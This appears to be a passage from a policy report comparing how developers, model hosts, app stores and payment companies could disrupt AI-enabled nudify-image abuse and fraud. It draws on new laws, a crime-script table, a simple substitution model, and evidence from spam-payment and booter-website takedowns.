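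One city's lawyers did well to get ten of 16 sites closed or restricted. But a site that blocks only Californians can still serve everyone else, the operators may have opened other sites, and many more nudify sites were still running in 2026. The payment was also small for a trade in which one service's sales probably run to millions of dollars.

Suing operators one at a time is slow, and Meta's lawsuit against an app company had produced no public result by early December 2026. California's Assembly Bill 621, in force since January 2026, makes it easier to act against the companies that operators depend on. Victims and public prosecutors can sue businesses that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what it does. This gives hosting and payment companies a legal reason to intervene at the acquisition stage of the crime script.

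The city attorney also targeted suppliers by writing to Apple and Google in July 2026, and Apple removed several apps without a trial. Virginia and Oregon go further in their lawsuits over Grok, challenging how a provider designed its own service. A win for the states would matter most for provider-run models and would be harder to apply to a developer who published a model and has no service to redesign.

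### Making or requesting an image

Britain already prohibited sharing intimate deepfakes when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought both offences into force on 6 February 2026. A minister signed the regulations on 15 January, the day after xAI restricted "undressing" edits on Grok. Prosecutors therefore could not use either offence against people for the edits they had made with Grok during the surge.

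The creation offence covers people who make an image but never show it to anyone, whom laws on sharing could not reach. It applies however the image is made, so it also covers someone who uses an open model at home. The request offence covers people on 4chan who ask others to make images for them.

Both offences are difficult to enforce. A private image usually comes to light only if somebody finds it on a device, and anonymous forum users are hard to identify. A new law also does little to raise the risk for offenders if the police don't act on reports, and some Australian victims told Flynn and colleagues that this had happened. The law may still work by removing excuses, particularly for teenagers who see a fake as a joke.

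The government also planned to make these "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act, according to Hanson and Levitt. Platforms would then have to take steps to prevent them, which would shift some of the work from the police to companies that can see the requests.

### Publication, removal and deletion

The US Take It Down Act covers both real and AI-made intimate images. Publishing such an image of an adult without consent can lead to up to two years in prison, or up to three if the image shows a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform requirements.

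The British duty in section 100 has the same deadline but is wider. It also covers search engines, which have to stop showing the image in their results, and copies that the platform identifies as "substantially the same", so an offender should not be able to evade the duty by cropping the picture. If the regulator, Ofcom, orders a company to comply and it fails to do so without a reasonable excuse, the company commits an offence. Its executives could face prison, according to Kingsley Napley.

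Ministers can also set up a register of intimate images so that platforms can recognise copies without waiting for a new report. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced in November that platforms would have to remove users as soon as they shared child sexual abuse imagery.

Short deadlines encourage platforms to delete images before checking the reports, so false reports can get lawful pictures removed. The British Act lets a platform refuse to remove an image if it considers the image lawful or thinks the person reporting it is neither the subject nor acting for them. But the Act's fast complaints procedure is for people who reported an image, not for those whose posts were removed. A slower process would harm victims, since other users can save copies within minutes.

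Neither removal duty stops an offender from generating another picture. Section 102 would help a little by letting courts order a convicted offender to delete the images in the case and other intimate images of the same person. An offender who disobeyed could face up to five years in prison. The order would cover only material that the offender possesses or controls, so copies saved by other people would remain. It would also leave any general-purpose model on the offender's computer.

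## The cases compared stage by stage

The table lists what each kind of company could do at each stage of the crime script and grades the evidence that it would help. "Observed effect" means somebody recorded a change in what users did or what victims lost, even if the measure was not the only possible cause. "Plausible but unmeasured" means there is reason to expect an effect but nobody has recorded one. "None" means the company has no practical measure at that stage. The last column covers banks, card companies, social networks, messaging services, dating sites, search engines, and domain and web hosting providers.

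| Stage | Developers | Model hosts | App stores | Payment or communication services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Refuse to help plan a fraud: plausible but unmeasured for provider-run models, none for open ones | None | Stop adverts and search suggestions for nudify apps: plausible but unmeasured | Reject nudify adverts and show legal warnings to people who search for the tools: plausible but unmeasured |
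| Acquisition | Filter sexual images out of training data: observed effect on what people built with one model | Remove models of real people: plausible but unmeasured | Reject and remove nudify apps: plausible but unmeasured | Drop nudify sites from search results, suspend their domains, limit fake profiles: plausible but unmeasured |
| Execution | Refuse requests and suspend accounts: observed effect for provider-run models, none for open ones | Filter apps that run on the host's own computers: plausible but unmeasured; none for downloaded files | Require filters and retest listed apps: plausible but unmeasured | Refuse payments to nudify sites, question a fraud victim's transfer: plausible but unmeasured |
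| Exit | Delete stored images and keep evidence: plausible but unmeasured for provider-run models, none for open ones | Match new uploads against removed files: plausible but unmeasured | Withhold an app developer's income: plausible but unmeasured | Freeze accounts that receive stolen money: observed effect. Remove images: plausible but unmeasured |

Only three of the sixteen cells contain an observed effect, and two of those are changes in how people used a tool. People built far fewer sexual models on Stable Diffusion 2 after Stability AI filtered its training data, and public requests to Grok fell after xAI restricted it, but neither figure is a count of victims. The FBI's figures on frozen transfers cover losses, including losses from frauds that did not use AI.

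Civitai's ban on models of real people gets a lower grade because nobody measured whether total use fell.

The measures in the last column have the advantage of not depending on the type of model, but the column looks strong partly because it combines many kinds of company. A bank, for example, can do nothing about a fake nude that someone made for free. The app store column applies almost entirely to images.

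The table also lists what companies could do, but they often do less. Meta forbids adverts for nudify tools, yet Patane identified four networks of Facebook pages that ran such adverts between August 2025 and March 2026. Ding and colleagues call existing efforts against synthetic intimate imagery a "patchwork", and most of the measures in the table depend on a company that has its own reasons to act or not.

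### What makes a step a good place to intervene

A step is a good place to intervene if every track passes through it, the offender has few substitutes, someone identifiable controls it, and lawful users lose little when that person acts. Few steps meet all four conditions.

Every track that leads to a fake nude requires a picture of the victim. But nobody controls all the photographs of a person, and keeping them offline would burden lawful users far more than offenders. By contrast, Google or Apple can return no results for "undress" apps without inconveniencing many people, but someone who already has a web address doesn't need to search.

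Intervening at the open base model could affect the many tools that depend on it, but offenders can use older models instead, the developer loses control of the model at release, and removing sexual content affects lawful users too. An adapter made to depict a named woman is easier to deal with because a host can remove it with little effect on anyone else, although an image editor that needs only one photograph may replace it.

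In the fraud cases, receiving the money comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Every successful fraud requires this step, and banks control much of it. However, fraudsters have some substitutes, and honest customers will sometimes have to wait.

Identifying a company is of little use if it has no reason to act. British banks gained a reason in October 2024, when "tough new fraud reimbursement rules" took effect (Levi, 2025, *Human, institutional, political and technological factors involved in a public health approach*). A bank that has to refund victims saves its own money by stopping a fraud. No similar rule makes a search engine or a model host compensate the victim of a fake nude.

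### Counting the substitutes

The effect of closing one route depends heavily on how many others there are. The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose an offender can get through a stage by any of *n* routes, such as *n* different websites, and that each is open with probability *a*, independently of the others. The offender fails only if all the routes are closed, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The chance of getting through is therefore

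1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

If four routes are each open half the time, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Permanently closing one route lowers the chance to 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. Closing a second lowers it to 75 per cent, a third to 50 per cent and the last to zero. The last closure lowers the chance by eight times as much as the first. Somebody who measured the result after only the first closure would see little change and might conclude that closing routes was pointless.

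Making every route less reliable can work as well as closing some of them. If all four stay in use but each is open only 30 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through is 76 per cent, about the same as after closing two. Small obstacles on many sites could therefore be as effective as a few major closures.

The offender also has to get through the other stages. Suppose three stages have four routes each, as above, and a fourth has only one route, which is open half the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the whole script is about 41 per cent. Closing one route in an easy stage lowers this to 38 per cent, while closing the only route in the fourth stage lowers it to zero.

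In practice, *n* is the number of routes a particular person knows about and is willing to try. Some evidence comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. After police seized dozens of these sites, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, recorded who still tried to visit them. About 75 per cent of the internet addresses appeared at only one seized site. Some of those visitors may have known other, unseized sites, and one person can have several addresses. Still, many customers probably knew few alternatives. For a teenager who knows of one nudify app, closing it lowers the chance from 50 per cent to zero, at least until the teenager looks for another.

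### When routes are not independent

The formula overstates an offender's chance of success if several routes depend on the same supplier. Suppose the four websites never fail themselves but all rent one image generator, which works half the time. The chance of getting an image is then 50 per cent instead of 94. Closing one site would not change that chance, but closing the generator would stop all four sites from supplying images.

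Booters had this kind of structure. Some resold attacks from larger booters, and Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers accounted for 97 per cent of the automated orders that still arrived at seized sites. When police took down one large service in April 2018, several smaller ones disappeared too. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues say they believe the smaller services had subcontracted their attacks to the large one.

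Nudify sites that look separate can also be connected. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) found that several brands had listed the same companies as their owners and used nearly identical payment pages. A payment company that recognised the common owner could stop payments to several sites with one decision.

A shared supplier is useful for prevention only if it can still withdraw what it supplies. If a hundred nudify sites each run their own copy of the same open model, the developer cannot switch any of them off.

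Closing one route can also affect the others. In December 2018 the FBI closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 per cent of the recovering market. The formula leaves out the possibility that a surviving site becomes easier to find as customers ask where to go next, and the possibility that news of arrests frightens people away from sites the police never touched.

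### How the image cases differ from the fraud cases

Many people who make a fake nude have one particular person in mind, while fraudsters approach many people and hardly care which of them pays. Someone who makes a fake nude with a ready-made service needs no skill or helpers. Fraudsters more often work in groups and for money, and even with a language model they need accounts, practice and someone to receive payments.

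Whether an offender needs a particular victim probably affects displacement. A fraudster who loses one victim can move to the next, so a bank that stops a transfer protects its customer but may not reduce the number of frauds. Someone who wants a picture of a particular classmate has no use for a picture of a stranger, and if the tool fails, that person has to find another tool or give up. Measures against fraud should therefore aim to make each attempt less profitable, while a small obstacle may be enough to stop someone from making an image.

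Payment has a different role in image abuse than in fraud. The maker of an image may pay an operator a few cents, or nothing. Blocking that payment increases the effort, but has no effect on an offender who uses a free tool. In fraud, the victim's payment is the whole purpose, so blocking it removes the reward. The operator of a nudify service is closer to the fraudster, since the operator harms many people and does it for money. So is a blackmailer who threatens to send a fake nude to the victim's family.

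The harm also happens at different times. A cloned voice harms hardly anyone until a fraudster uses it, and a bank can sometimes recover the money days later. A sexual image violates its subject as soon as it exists, although people may disagree about how much harm it does if only its maker ever sees it. The maker can publish it at any time, and the subject cannot know whether every copy is gone. Late measures are therefore more useful against fraud, because removing an image can prevent further harm but does not undo the harm already done.

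### What happened when spammers lost their banks

Gibson and colleagues cite research on spam as a precedent for cutting off payments to nudify sites. In 2010, American computer scientists collected almost a billion links from spam emails that advertised medicines, counterfeit watches and pirated software. They bought goods from the sites and traced which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

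The researchers judged each possible intervention by its cost to carry out and its cost to the sellers, including both the price of a replacement and the income lost while arranging it. A new domain could cost less than a dollar. A new merchant account, which a seller needs to accept cards, took days or weeks to set up, and the payment company would hold back part of the seller's income as security. Banking therefore looked like the step with the fewest substitutes.

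The 95 per cent figure describes how concentrated the business was. It is not the effect of an intervention, because the researchers did not close any accounts. A follow-up study came closer to measuring such an effect. It covered 40 sales programmes over about two years, during which pharmaceutical and software brand owners complained to card networks about particular merchant accounts. The accounts usually disappeared within a month of a complaint.

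Most sellers, however, found another bank. Of 48 accounts that drew complaints and fell out of use, 33 belonged to programmes whose next recorded sale went through a different bank. For ten accounts (21 per cent), the researchers never managed to buy from the programme again. The share was 18 per cent for the 185 accounts that fell out of use without a recorded complaint, so complaints alone did not put many more sellers out of business.

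The results for pirated software were more encouraging. Six of the 16 accounts that drew complaints had no later sales, compared with eight of the 44 that did not. These numbers are small, but sellers also told their partners that they were closing because they lacked a bank. The researchers attribute this to a major software company, which complained about every programme and then about each replacement account. In the terms of the substitution formula, the company closed the remaining routes as well as the first. Two programmes still kept their banks by dropping that company's products and selling other brands.

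Sellers adapted in ways that also lost them customers. When one pharmacy programme began asking new buyers for photo identification to catch investigators, a partner complained that only about a tenth of orders went through. Others disguised medicines as cosmetics or groceries in their payment records. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* reports that by 2016 rogue payment companies were sharing blacklists to filter out test purchases while letting real customers through. Investigators have to keep changing their methods to maintain this kind of pressure.

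### Closing websites that sell denial-of-service attacks

The evidence on booters is better because researchers could count attacks directly. They ran decoy computers that resembled the badly configured machines attackers use, and recorded each attempt to exploit them. They compared the weekly number of attacks with the number expected from the earlier trend and the time of year. The first three rows of the table come from Collier and colleagues and the last two from Vu and colleagues.

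| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large forum closes its market for booters, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize one large service, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant effect | – |

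The December 2022 operation took half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 services affected, 25 came back, typically in less than a day, but their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. Total attacks also fell but recovered within weeks, probably because customers used new services or other methods. Attacks often fall around Christmas, so the operation may have caused only part of the drop. All 11 services affected by the smaller operation in May 2023 returned.

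The forum's decision had the longest effect, although it took no booters offline. Customers lost the main place where they could find and compare services. But within weeks of the closure there were also several arrests, and the forum was linked to some unusually large attacks, so the closure may not have caused the whole fall.

Warnings also seem to have worked. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. The adverts cost a few thousand pounds. According to Vu and colleagues, the effect vanished soon after the adverts ended.

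Payment companies also had a measurable effect. In 2014 PayPal began closing the accounts of booters that researchers reported to it. Among 23 services the researchers followed, the share that could accept PayPal fell from over 70 per cent to a low of about 10 per cent, and seven closed. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy studied the leaked records of vDOS, a large booter that earned over $597,000 in two years. PYMNTS reported that vDOS's revenue fell from a peak of more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000 after PayPal acted. Only 11 per cent of its PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues think the service probably still made a profit until police arrested its operators.

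### How far these results apply to nudify sites and fraud

Nudify sites, like booters, sell cheap access to people with little technical skill and can replace a domain quickly. Namecheap had registered 40 of the 49 booter domains that police seized in December 2022, and it also registered many of the nudify sites that ISD listed. It seems reasonable to expect that a large takedown of nudify sites would, as with booters, sharply reduce visits to the seized sites and cause a smaller, temporary fall in total use. Closing one big site may not reduce total use even temporarily. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading nudify sites had 4 per cent more visits in October 2025 than six months earlier, although the forum MrDeepFakes had closed in the meantime.

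However, a temporary fall is less useful for images than for denial-of-service attacks. A denial-of-service attack usually lasts only minutes, so six weeks with fewer attacks spares people harm even if the attacks later return to their old level. Someone who cannot make a fake nude this week may make the same one next month, and it may then circulate for years. The delay prevents that harm only if the person loses interest in the meantime. Someone who is curious or has just been through a break-up may well do so, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

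Unlike booter customers, some nudify customers can also replace the service by downloading an open model and making images themselves. Most probably would not, since they chose a website that required no skill, but a takedown would encourage the most determined to try.

The PayPal results are the most relevant to nudify sites, because vDOS also had willing customers, most of whom did not pay in cryptocurrency although they could. The results suggest that losing card payments could halve a site's income without closing it. However, many nudify sites already take cryptocurrency, and those that depend on cards often use an intermediary. A payment company can find such sites through checks it already has to make. According to a statement published by the FTC, the American consumer protection regulator, payment processors must learn what a merchant sells and check whether the merchant is on a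 list of those that card networks have excluded. They may also have to look at how many customers dispute their payments. That last check is unlikely to catch a nudify site, because its customers get what they paid for and the victims are other people.

The cases also differ in who complains. Brand owners had lawyers, money and a commercial interest in pursuing each new merchant account. A woman in a fake nude usually has none of these and may not know which site made it, so a regulator or card company would have to take the brand owner's place and buy test images of people who do not exist.

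The search warnings would be the easiest measure to copy. A search company could show them in some regions and not in others, as happened by accident with Britain and the United States. Measuring their effect would be harder, because no decoy computer records fake nudes as they are made. The closest equivalent is the group of decoy image editors that AI Forensics ran on Hugging Face for a week. If researchers ran such editors for months, they could see whether requests fell in the regions with warnings, although they would miss people who use other tools.

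These results are much weaker evidence about fraud, where the victim may retry a payment to help a supposed partner. Levi finds very limited evidence of what works against online fraud against the public. The European Banking Authority credits stronger customer identity checks with helping to reduce payment fraud, but these checks mainly stop thieves who use someone else's account. In romance and impersonation fraud, the real customer logs in and approves the transfer.

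Arrests are unlikely to make up the difference. In British figures to March 2023, only 3,904 frauds, or 0.35 per cent of those the police recorded, ended in criminal charges, and many offenders are abroad. Levi gives a more hopeful example from the 1990s, when British banks and police began sharing information about cheque and card fraud, and losses fell significantly. The banks and police acted under pressure from ministers, and the banks later had to help pay for the policing.
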